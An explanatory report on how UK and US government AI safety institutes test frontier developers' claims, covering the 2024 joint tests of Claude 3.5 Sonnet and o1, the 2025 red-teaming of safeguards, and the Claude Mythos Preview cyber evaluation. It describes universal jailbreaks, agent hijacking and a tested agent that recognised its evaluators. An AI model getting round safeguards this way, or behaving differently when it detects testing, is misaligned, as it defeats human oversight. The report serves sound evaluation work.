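# How government AI safety institutes check frontier developers' claims about risk

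## What the institutes are and how they check a developer's claim

Government AI safety institutes are public bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and for weaknesses in the protections around them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and a centre in the US Commerce Department, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), work closely with the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Both institutes concentrate on these models and often test them before public release. They can usually do so only because the developer gives them access.

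The institutes check developer claims, which are companies' statements about what their models can do or how well their safeguards work. Safeguards are measures, such as trained refusals and filters, that should stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Validation means that a body other than the developer tests whether a claim holds.

### Why a developer's word may not settle the matter

Developers hold most of the evidence about their models because, until release, nobody else can run one without the company's permission. The company picks the tests, decides how much effort to spend on them and chooses which results to publish. Those results usually appear in a system card, the document in which a developer reports its own and outsiders' tests of a model. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from 2025, is nearly 150 pages long and covers hacking tests and a long series of AI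 research tasks. Some of the test suites are internal to Anthropic, so outsiders cannot rerun them to check the scores.

According to *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government set up its institute partly because most evaluations of the most advanced systems were taking place inside the top companies, and nobody outside could verify the results. Developers also had no common standard of quality. The government attributed the knowledge gap between industry and everyone else to technical complexity, competitive pressure, legal issues and safety concerns. Some of the secrecy is defensible, since a full account of how a model helped with a chemical weapon would itself be dangerous.

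The company that writes a system card has a stake in what it concludes. A low risk rating lets the company launch on schedule, and an alarming one may also help it by advertising how powerful the model is, so a legislator may have reason to doubt either. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the White House settled the details of new hacking tests in August 2026, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. The Federation of American Scientists argued in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that "institutional faith" cannot replace verifiable evidence for AI's high-stakes outputs.

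The US road safety agency crash-tests cars itself, publishes the data and uses it to set national standards, as ABC News noted in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The AI institutes similarly do some testing themselves and publish some of the results, but they set no binding standards.

### The two bodies since 2023

The UK institute was the first. The Frontier AI Taskforce, a team that ministers had spent four months building, became the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. It sits within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. By February 2024 it had about two dozen researchers and, according to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, had begun pre-deployment testing, which means testing a model before its public release with access the developer provides.

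On 14 February 2025 the Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle said that its work would not change, but the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team on criminal misuse and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed the institute's stated focus, which no longer covered studies like one that the AI Safety Institute (2024) had described a year earlier. In that experiment, a language model gave career advice to a teenager who liked French and history. The model suggested diplomacy 93% of the time when it was told that the parents were affluent, and 13% of the time when it was told that they were less so.

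The American body grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In April 2024 it and the UK institute agreed to test models jointly and to share research and model access. In August 2024 it signed its first agreements with developers, under which Anthropic and OpenAI would give it access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

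On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. Carvao (2025) read the change as a shift in emphasis from safety to secure innovation, and found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory because the centre would uphold national security standards that were not supposed to limit innovators. A few days earlier, Lutnick had described a place where people could ask whether someone had checked a model, but said "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

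The centre's latest name followed an executive order of September 2026 that, according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, told all departments to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". The centre's current remit, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattack and biological and chemical weapons. Its remit also includes serving as industry's main point of contact in government and guarding American technology against "burdensome" foreign regulation. Those duties may conflict with checking the industry's claims. The centre has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its results.

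### What the agreements allow

Neither body can block a release. The UK government wrote in 2023 that its institute was not a regulator and would not be responsible for release decisions, and the institute has called itself "a secondary check". The American agreements of 2024 were memoranda of understanding, which *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described as not legally binding.

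The US centre extended the arrangement to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and renegotiated the earlier deals to match the Commerce Secretary's directives. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on models that had not been released. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. The UK institute has a similar set of partners. It described voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2025, signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind that December and began a collaboration with Microsoft in May 2026.

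One reason for developers to take part is that tests for national security risks need expertise that only the institutes and their partner agencies hold, according to Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, in ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. A company can't easily check whether its model can reveal a state secret about weapons, because the company doesn't know the secret.

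The US government has added new schemes, but they remain voluntary. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, directs agencies to set a classified threshold of cyber capability. A model that passes it becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days of access before they release the model to selected partners. In September 2026 President Trump gathered technology leaders at the White House for a further accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves".

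A developer can stop giving an institute access to its models. Anthropic had earlier given government researchers models at several stages of development, along with internal security information. But eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in September 2026 it withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute before launch. Developers of open-weight models publish the models' parameters, so anyone can run and test them without the developer granting access. The US centre assessed one such model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, after its release in June 2026.

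### The steps of a joint test

In a joint test, both institutes examine the same model, each with its own tasks. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (November 2024) records one such test. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) explains the reasoning behind many of the steps.

1. Agreement. The developer and the institutes settle the terms on which testers get in. Both sides have secrets to protect. The UK institute gives each company and each exercise a code name and restricts access to named staff. It also wants guarantees that developers will not log its test questions, so that the tests keep their value.

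2. Scope. The institutes choose which risks to examine. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet they took biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of the safeguards. The UK institute described a tiered approach in 2024: automated tests that take a few days, then one to two weeks of partly manual work if something looks worrying, then several weeks of expert probing if there is a large jump in ability. It writes down its methods and drafts the form of its report before the model arrives, as an examiner writes the mark scheme before reading the scripts.

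3. Access to a model version. The version the public gets will refuse many dangerous requests, which hides what the model could do if someone broke the safeguards. The UK institute therefore asks for a "helpful-only" version as well, one without the trained refusals, and for the ability to switch other safeguards off and to train the model further. An engineer who wants an engine's true top speed removes the speed limiter for the same reason. Developers often supply the US centre with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. The UK institute has also considered doing most of its testing on an earlier, similar "proxy" model to gain time, but how similar is similar enough was an open question.

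4. Elicitation. This is the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability, through better prompts, extra tools and a larger computing budget. A sprinter in walking boots will post a slow time, and a badly equipped model will post a low score. The size of the effect matters a good deal for validation: in mid-2026 the UK institute reported that raising the usual caps on computing changes both the measured ability and how fast the frontier appears to move. So a reassuring result may reflect a weak model or a weak test. Elicitation can err the other way too, if testers tune the model on the very tasks they later score, and the UK institute keeps the two sets of tasks apart.

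5. Scoring against reference models. A raw score means little alone, so the institutes give the same tasks to earlier or rival models, and sometimes to human experts. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet the comparison set was its own previous version and two OpenAI models. Many hacking tests are capture-the-flag tasks, self-contained exercises that the model solves by finding a hidden string, like a treasure hunt with a single prize. Others use a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which testers can safely try a multi-step attack. Firefighters train in purpose-built burning houses on the same principle. Where answers are longer, a second model usually grades them against a rubric from human experts.

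6. Comments from the developer. The institutes shared their findings with Anthropic before it released the model. At this stage a company can dispute a result or repair a safeguard. The UK institute gives its feedback without any warranty of accuracy, and the time can be short, because the launch date belongs to the developer.

7. Publication. The UK institute aims to publish only a selection of its results, and the AI Security Institute explained in November 2024 that they often contain sensitive material. The public account of the Claude 3.5 Sonnet test gives American findings on biology and none from the British side, which chose not to publish them. The developer, meanwhile, can describe the exercise in its system card.

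Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, complicates every testing step because it can change how the model behaves, as drivers slow down near a speed camera. In April 2026 the UK institute described placing an open-source AI agent in a sealed test environment. Despite the staff's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its operators was. The UK institute wrote in 2024 that the science was too young for anyone to certify a model as safe, and results like this one don't suggest that certification is closer.

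### Four kinds of check

When a launch post mentions that a government institute tested the model, the phrase can cover quite different things.

Repeating the developer's test checks only whether the reported number is right. Public collections of tasks make this easy, since the developer, the institute and a university can all run the same ones. But the repeated test has any flaws that were in the original design, and the model's training data may have included the public tasks.

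An institute's own test can find something the developer never looked for, and the developer can't prepare for a test it hasn't seen. The UK institute wrote many of its tasks privately and keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. But outsiders can't rerun its tests either, so they have to trust the institute.

To attack a model's safeguards, testers look for a jailbreak, which is a way of getting past them. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. In 2023 the UK institute and the company Faculty AI broke one language model's safeguards immediately with basic prompts, and their more sophisticated methods took only a couple of hours. By 2025 both institutes were attacking successive versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a filter system that spots and blocks jailbreaks, before the company deployed them, as Anthropic recounted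 in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. A successful attack disproves a claim that the safeguards hold, but a failed one shows only that these testers found no way through in the time they had.

In a document review, the institute reads the developer's internal results, security information or safety case without running new tests of the model. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, comparable to the calculations an engineer submits for a bridge. Document review is probably the weakest check on a company's honesty, since the company wrote the documents, but it can cover matters that tests of the model can't, such as the company's internal security.

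### Four questions for each case

How much an institute's work adds to a developer's word depends on the answers to four questions.

1. What did the developer claim, and was the claim precise enough for a test to contradict it?
2. What access did the institute get: which version of the model, with which safeguards, and for how long?
3. What did the institute find, and by which kind of check?
4. Who published the finding, the institute in its own words or the developer on its behalf?

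## The first joint tests: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and the safeguard tests of 2025

On 19 November 2024 the UK institute and the US centre (then the US AI Safety Institute) published the results of parallel tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) reports that they had never shared such results before. They published a second set, on OpenAI's o1, on 18 December.

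The percentages below are too old to show what current models can do. Epoch AI's *o1* ranks o1 124th of 248 tracked models, down from first of 86 at its release. None of the models in the 2024 tests could solve even half of the UK hacking tasks meant for someone with one to three years' experience. In spring 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated multi-step attack from start to finish. The two technical reports, of 47 and 34 pages, are still useful because they describe the methods in enough detail for an outsider to judge the tests as well as the models.

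### What the institutes measured in 2024

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abilities and safeguards. For o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested the same abilities but not the safeguards.

In biology, the US centre used 1,166 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of practical research tasks with a baseline set by PhD-level experts. Claude scored well below the experts on lab protocols, cloning and scientific figures, and about level with them on reading data tables. With a Python interpreter and standard biology software, it slightly beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences. o1 came close to the experts on the sequence questions. It matched them on 33 cloning questions when the testers ran each question 20 times and took the most common answer.

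To check whether o1 was picking answers by elimination, the US testers also rewrote some of the sequence questions without the multiple choices. The scores of o1 and most other models fell. Many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 where the answer key had 379. The UK institute withheld its biology results for o1, as it had for Claude.

To test hacking ability, the US centre used Cybench, a set of 40 public capture-the-flag tasks from professional competitions. Each model got ten attempts at each task, with up to 100 steps per attempt, and the testers counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. The UK institute used 47 tasks, including 32 it had developed privately, and its experts graded them by the skill they required. The levels included "technical non-expert", such as a software engineer with little security knowledge, and "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with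 one to three years in the profession. Few of the tasks were above apprentice level.

UK staff also worked with Claude on tasks it had failed, to see how much help it needed. On one hard task, Claude repeatedly found two of the three weaknesses but could not finish the core of the task, even with hints.

To test AI development skills, the US centre gave each model nine machine-learning problems and scored the improvement it made from 0% (no improvement) to 100% (the best human result). The UK institute used 14 families of software and reasoning tasks, which take a human expert between five minutes and 20 hours.

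The table gives the main scores, with the best reference model's score in brackets. For the o1 test the institutes added the upgraded Claude to the reference models, which already included OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o.

| Test | Tasks | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US hacking tasks | 40 | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| UK hacking, non-expert level | 29 in the Claude test | 90% (82%) | 79% (90%) |
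| UK hacking, apprentice level | 14, then 13 | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| US machine-learning problems | 9 | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| UK software engineering | part of the 14 families | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| UK general reasoning | part of the 14 families | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

Most of these gaps are too small to mean much. Claude led on the UK apprentice tasks by five solved to four and trailed on the US hacking tasks by 13 to 14. The institutes warned that smaller differences might fall within the margin of error.

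The upgraded Claude appears in both reports, as the subject of one and a reference model in the other, which gives a rough check on how steady the scores are. It scored 57% on the US machine-learning problems in November and 49% in December, while its score on the UK apprentice tasks rose from 36% to 46%. For the second report, the US testers had changed the limits on each attempt, and the UK set had one task fewer. An eight- or ten-point gap between two models in these tables could therefore come from differences in the tests rather than the models. The o1 report is also inconsistent about o1's score on the apprentice tasks, which is 46% in the summary and 36% in the body.

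o1 solved every US hacking task that any of the other models solved, plus three cryptography tasks that none of them could. A legislator could have learned from this that o1 was a step up in hacking ability in one narrow area.

### What the testers could not establish

Both institutes said their access before release was limited but didn't say how many days it lasted. They expected users with more time to find techniques that would raise the scores. They also spent far less on each task than it would cost to pay a human to do it, which could make the models look weaker than they are.

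The institutes received an early version of o1. It made errors when calling software tools and formatting its answers, and the testers had to adapt their set-up to help it recover. In one family of UK tasks, where a model has to notice that a tool is faulty, o1 succeeded 24% of the time and the older o1-preview 73%. This probably reflects the early version's trouble with tools more than any real decline. The institutes made no claim about other versions of o1, including the one OpenAI released, and the UK institute said it could not assess the upper limit of o1's hacking abilities.

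The step limit may also have hidden some of o1's ability. The US testers found that Claude's success rate would have been less than one percentage point lower with 50 steps instead of 100, which suggested that extra steps would add little for that model. But o1 kept solving tasks at step counts where the other models had levelled off.

The biology tests measured risk less directly. The US centre tested ordinary research skills and left out knowledge of biological weapons. It wrote that it remained uncertain how o1's abilities would translate into real-world risk, and that studies of people doing laboratory work with a model's help would be better evidence. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* described all the findings as preliminary, although specialists from the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and other agencies helped with the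 tests.

### Whether the models were safe to release

In both reports, the institutes warned against taking the results as showing whether a model was "safe or appropriate for release", because the tests covered only a few subjects and the size of a risk depends on many other factors.

Some readers took the tests that way regardless. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Releases Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku* (2024) said that Anthropic had worked with the two institutes on pre-release testing "to ensure" that the model met ASL-2, a level on the company's own safety scale. The article came out on 7 November, 12 days before the institutes published their disclaimer, so readers at the time had no government document to check it against.

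The tests did not amount to approval, as the jailbreak results show. The UK testers took an attack they had written for the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet and used it unchanged on the new one. The model complied with 78% of the harmful requests in a public test set on the first attempt, and with 98% when the testers allowed five attempts. Some jailbreaks impair a model so much that its answers are useless, so the testers also gave it hard science questions with and without the attack. Its accuracy was 60.6% without the attack and 60.1% with it.

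The US centre tried four attacks, most of them already public. Without an attack, 98% of the model's answers to harmful requests got the lowest mark for helpfulness, 1 out of 5. Under each attack, at least half got a 4 or a 5. The marker was a helpful-only version of the same Claude model, and it gave exactly the same mark as staff on 32 of 50 sample answers. This marking was crude, but the difference between the results with and without attacks is far larger than its errors. NIST's published conclusion was that testers could routinely get past the safeguards, as they could with other companies' models at the time.

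Anthropic had published its own account, the *Model Card Addendum*, when it released the model in October. The addendum, which served as the system card, mentioned the joint tests in one sentence of its introduction and gave no result there. It reported that the new model refused 89.2% of the toxic requests in a public collection of chatbot conversations, down from 96.4% for its predecessor, and wrongly refused harmless requests about half as often. These figures cover people who ask openly, while the institutes measured what happens when someone tries to get round a refusal. A reader needs both measurements to know how well the safeguards worked.

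However, the institutes' findings don't contradict Anthropic's main safety claim. Anthropic had rated the model's new ability to operate a computer at ASL-2 because it saw no signs of catastrophic risk, and weak safeguards matter less if a model can't do anything catastrophic. The capability scores broadly fit that judgement, since the model was close to its rivals in most tests and below the experts in most of the biology tests. But the institutes didn't endorse the rating, and their tests weren't designed to check it.

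The gap in the public record was longer for o1. OpenAI (2024) said in its system card of 5 December that the two institutes had tested a version of the model, but that their results were "not included in this report". The institutes published them 13 days later. In the card, OpenAI also described the o1 family as its most robust models so far, with substantial gains on its hardest jailbreak tests. On a set of difficult requests that OpenAI had written, o1 avoided unsafe answers 92% of the time, against 71% for GPT-4o.

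In the joint exercise, the institutes tested o1's capabilities but not the company's claim about its safeguards, which was precise enough that an outside test could have contradicted it. The version they had lacked some of the protections planned for release, so a jailbreak test on it would have shown little about the released product.

### The safeguard tests of 2025

By 2025 the institutes' work with OpenAI and Anthropic had moved towards safeguards, and the testers had much more access. A forum post of June 2024, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, had guessed that the UK institute got only the shallowest access to the first model of that name, because Anthropic would otherwise have said so. Anthropic's silence is weak evidence, but the guess fits how little the companies disclosed at the time. On 12 September 2025 both companies published accounts of the access they had since given.

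OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two separate projects. In one, the US centre looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer and websites on a person's behalf. The centre used early access to learn how the system was built, then attacked the released version in July. It found two previously unknown flaws that, under certain conditions, could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and pose as the user on sites where that user had logged in.

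The centre's staff at first thought that OpenAI's other protections would stop anyone from exploiting the flaws. They then got past those protections by combining the flaws with a way of hijacking the AI agent itself. The combined attack worked about half the time. They used ChatGPT Agent to help with the search. OpenAI says it fixed both flaws within one business day of the report.

In the other project, from May 2025, the UK institute attacked the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons and similar misuse. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only versions of the models, and internal policy documents. The testers could read the reasoning of the AI monitors that watch for misuse. OpenAI also switched off individual protections so that the testers could study the others one at a time, and turned off the system that bans abusive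 accounts.

The two teams met about once a week. The institute attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. The institute filed more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, including universal jailbreaks. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, others by correcting how it enforced its policies, and others by retraining its filters. OpenAI did not say how long these fixes took.

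Anthropic described a similar arrangement for its Constitutional Classifiers, in which the testers kept finding weaknesses after deployment. The testers had access to models with every level of protection from none to full, documents on the safeguards' design and known weaknesses, and the filters' scores for each message. The teams were in contact daily during critical phases.

Anthropic listed five kinds of weakness or attack that the testers found. Most were ways of disguising a harmful request so that the filter missed it, and one was an automated method that improved a weak attack until it worked universally. One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to redesign the structure of its safeguards, because patching that one attack would have left the system vulnerable to similar ones. Anthropic said it had patched one other group of weaknesses, but it gave no total or dates.

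The public record includes two flaws in ChatGPT Agent and more than a dozen reports on OpenAI's biological safeguards, but no count for Claude. It gives a repair time only for the two ChatGPT Agent flaws.

The institutes added almost nothing of their own. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* is a few paragraphs long, contains no findings and refers readers to OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation*, published on 25 September 2025, does the same.

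The UK institute's verdict is therefore public only in OpenAI's words. OpenAI reported the institute's view that the safeguards had become substantially stronger, and that by the end a universal attack required sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms. The institute linked to this account on its own site and would presumably have objected if it were false, so it deserves some weight. But a legislator who went to the institute's site to check whether the safeguards had improved would have been directed to OpenAI's account.

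OpenAI also argued that some of the failures would be much harder for a real attacker to find, since real attackers have no inside documents and risk losing their accounts. That is reasonable, but the institutes had noted in 2024 that the public, with more time than any test allows, would probably find better ways around a model's safeguards.

### Measuring an ability and finding a fault

The tests of 2024 and 2025 produced different kinds of knowledge, for different people.

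When an institute measures what a model can do, it can compare the result with those of other models. The developer can't make the result obsolete overnight, because the ability stays in the model. A security agency can use it to plan defences, and a legislator can use it to ask whether the developer's account of the risk is plausible. Publishing a success rate on 40 hacking tasks helps an attacker very little. The measurement is useful mainly to people outside the company, who can't get it any other way.

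Fault reports mainly help the company that can make the repairs. Publishing the details before a repair would help attackers, and afterwards they describe a version of the product that no longer exists. The number of faults is also hard to interpret. More than a dozen reports could mean that OpenAI's safeguards were poor, that the UK testers were good, or that they had unusually deep access, and there is no comparable figure for another company. The count also doesn't show how many faults remain. Outsiders can be certain only that the safeguards had faults when testing began.

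Finding flaws is no less important than scoring models. People who used ChatGPT Agent were safer once OpenAI had fixed the two flaws, and no one can claim that a table of scores made them safer. The institutes also planned to help developers from the start. When the US centre signed its first agreements, NIST said it would give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements, and the UK institute describes its purpose as informing governments and helping developers.

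The two purposes conflict over publication. A company gains when a government team finds its faults privately, which gives it a reason to open up its systems, but it gains less from a published government report that its safeguards are easy to break. OpenAI wrote in its September account that continuing collaboration could be more valuable than one-off tests before a release. That is probably true for OpenAI, but outsiders learned more from the one-off tests.

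Institutes can publish how well safeguards hold up without explaining how to break them. In their 2024 tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they reported the success rates of their attacks but identified the attacks only by labels such as "Known Attack #1". That was easier because similar attacks were already public and worked on every company's models. By 2025 the attacks that still worked were new and specific to one company's defences, so there was more reason for secrecy. Even so, the institutes could have published a success rate, or an estimate of the hours of expert work a successful attack took, without disclosing the method.

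In February 2026 the UK institute published attack research in its own name, describing an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Five months earlier, OpenAI had relayed the institute's view that the safeguards were much stronger. Both statements can be true, since a defence can improve a great deal and still fail against a better attack.

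## Claude Mythos Preview: the UK institute tests a developer's warning

In 2024 and 2025 the institutes tested models that their developers considered safe enough to release. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release to the general public. The UK institute had early access and published its own results six days later. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that no other government body outside the United States received the model for safety testing.

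### What Anthropic claimed

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities (weaknesses that an attacker could use), including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic wrote that AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting them. The company gave access to the model to 11 partners, among them Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a comparable tool. It also offered them up to $100 million in free use.

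The technical evidence came out the same day in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026). In one experiment, models had to write exploits, or working attacks, for known flaws in the Firefox browser. The older Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely.

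Anthropic kept most of the flaws secret because over 99% of them still had no patch, and Carlini and colleagues admitted that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify". They offered two partial substitutes for the missing details. Contractors had checked 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them, so the headline figure of thousands is partly an extrapolation from that sample. The post also contained hashes of several undisclosed findings. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and it changes if the document does. When Anthropic publishes a finding, anyone can confirm that the company already held the same document in April. Until then, outsiders cannot use the hash to check whether the flaw is real.

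### The sceptics

Few people outside the partner organisations could try the model, so sceptics had to rely on what Anthropic had published. *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, by the AI critic Gary Marcus, argued that open-weight models could already do a fair amount of the same work in a simplified setting. Cal Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* cited a benchmark on which Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, and called the gap solid incremental progress. But the new model also failed about half as often, so the benchmark does little to settle whether the announcement was overblown.

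Other doubts concerned Anthropic's motive. *Against Credulous AI Hype*, a forum post, raised the possibility that Anthropic had published its claims without releasing the model to build excitement before going public. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* that organisations rarely "suffer commercial detriment by predicting calamity", though he still thought the model "a big deal". In the same article, Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity, said many colleagues saw the model as more of what they had expected.

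### What the UK institute found

The institute sorts its capture-the-flag tasks into four levels of difficulty. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It barely stood out on easier tasks. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* (2026) noted that it completed more than 85% of the apprentice tasks, in the same range as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6.

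The larger difference appeared on the institute's cyber ranges, where a model has to keep an attack going across many machines. The institute had two of them:

- "The Last Ones" simulates a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and the institute estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours.
- "Cooling Tower" simulates an attack on an industrial control system.

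Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. It failed to complete Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the office-computing part of that network, so the failure provides little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

The ranges were easier than most real targets. They had no active defenders and lacked defensive tools common in real networks, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. It also started with access to the network, which a real intruder must first obtain. Martin compared the result to a striker scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had network access, but could not say whether it would succeed against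 well-defended ones. AISI promised ranges with active monitoring and real-time response. A hardened range followed, and OpenAI models beat it in late 2026.

### How much computing the model was allowed

These scores depend on the token budget. A token is a short word or part of one, and a model uses tokens both to read and to write. The institute allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on the easier capture-the-flag tasks, 50 million on the harder ones and 100 million on the ranges. At the price Anthropic announced for partners after their free use runs out, 100 million tokens would cost at least $2,500 before any discount.

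Mythos Preview was still completing more steps when it reached the 100-million-token limit, so the institute expected it to do better with a larger budget. For *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the institute's researchers ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with budgets far above the usual ones. Newer models made better use of the extra tokens, so a test with a small fixed budget understates the newest models' abilities most. The paper compares such a test to examining a human expert under severe time pressure. Testing with both large and small budgets is useful to a government because it shows what a well-funded attacker could do and what is within reach of an ordinary criminal.

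The institute still uses the 2.5-million cap to track progress over time, because without it the best models succeed too often for it to calculate a trend. It measures the length of hacking task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). The estimate is less reliable for the longest tasks, because only six take a human eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even under the cap, so the test was too easy to show the limit of its ability.

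### The later version

The institute's April results came from an early version of the model. Anthropic then supplied a newer one, which did better:

| Model | Complete runs of The Last Ones | Complete runs of Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | none |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

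With only ten attempts, the difference between three successes and six could easily be chance. But the newer version also completed a range that no other model had completed. Project Glasswing's partners had been using this version since 7 April, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The institute's first report, which ministers and journalists quoted for a month, had therefore described a weaker model than the one already in use.

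This mix-up also explains part of the argument about GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released later in April. Sceptics pointed out that it matched Mythos Preview on several tests and that no catastrophe had followed. Epoch AI found that some of these comparisons used the early version of Mythos Preview, which did perform very similarly to GPT-5.5. Others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum, so no gap could appear. Mythos Preview scored higher than GPT-5.5 on newer, harder tests.

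### What the test confirmed and what it could not reach

Epoch AI separated two skills in Anthropic's claim: finding a flaw, and building an exploit for a flaw that someone already knows about.

The evidence on exploits is good. Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index and placed Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 two or three months ahead. The uncertainty ranges are wide: 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 for GPT-5.5. The index also includes the UK institute's own scores, so it is only partly independent of them.

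The institute's test showed that Claude Mythos Preview was a step up at attacking systems with weaknesses the testers had planted, and especially at linking many steps together. These abilities are close to what worried Anthropic most. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) lists the ability to turn flaws into complete chains of attack as one of the main reasons for the model's limited release.

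But the institute did not check the claim that had made the headlines, the thousands of unknown flaws in real software. To do so it would have needed Anthropic's list and experts to go through it, or a search of its own on real programs. Such evidence as exists comes from other places:

- Across 21 notable organisations, Epoch AI counted 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April 2026 than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. This could reflect a better model, or simply the money that Project Glasswing put into searching.
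- Mozilla, which makes Firefox, judged the model as good as elite security researchers, though it found no new types of flaw.
- In curl, a heavily audited piece of software that other AI tools had already scanned, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools.
- The security company XBOW found that the model missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* (2026). XBOW added that giving GPT-5.5 more time was often as good or better, and cheaper.

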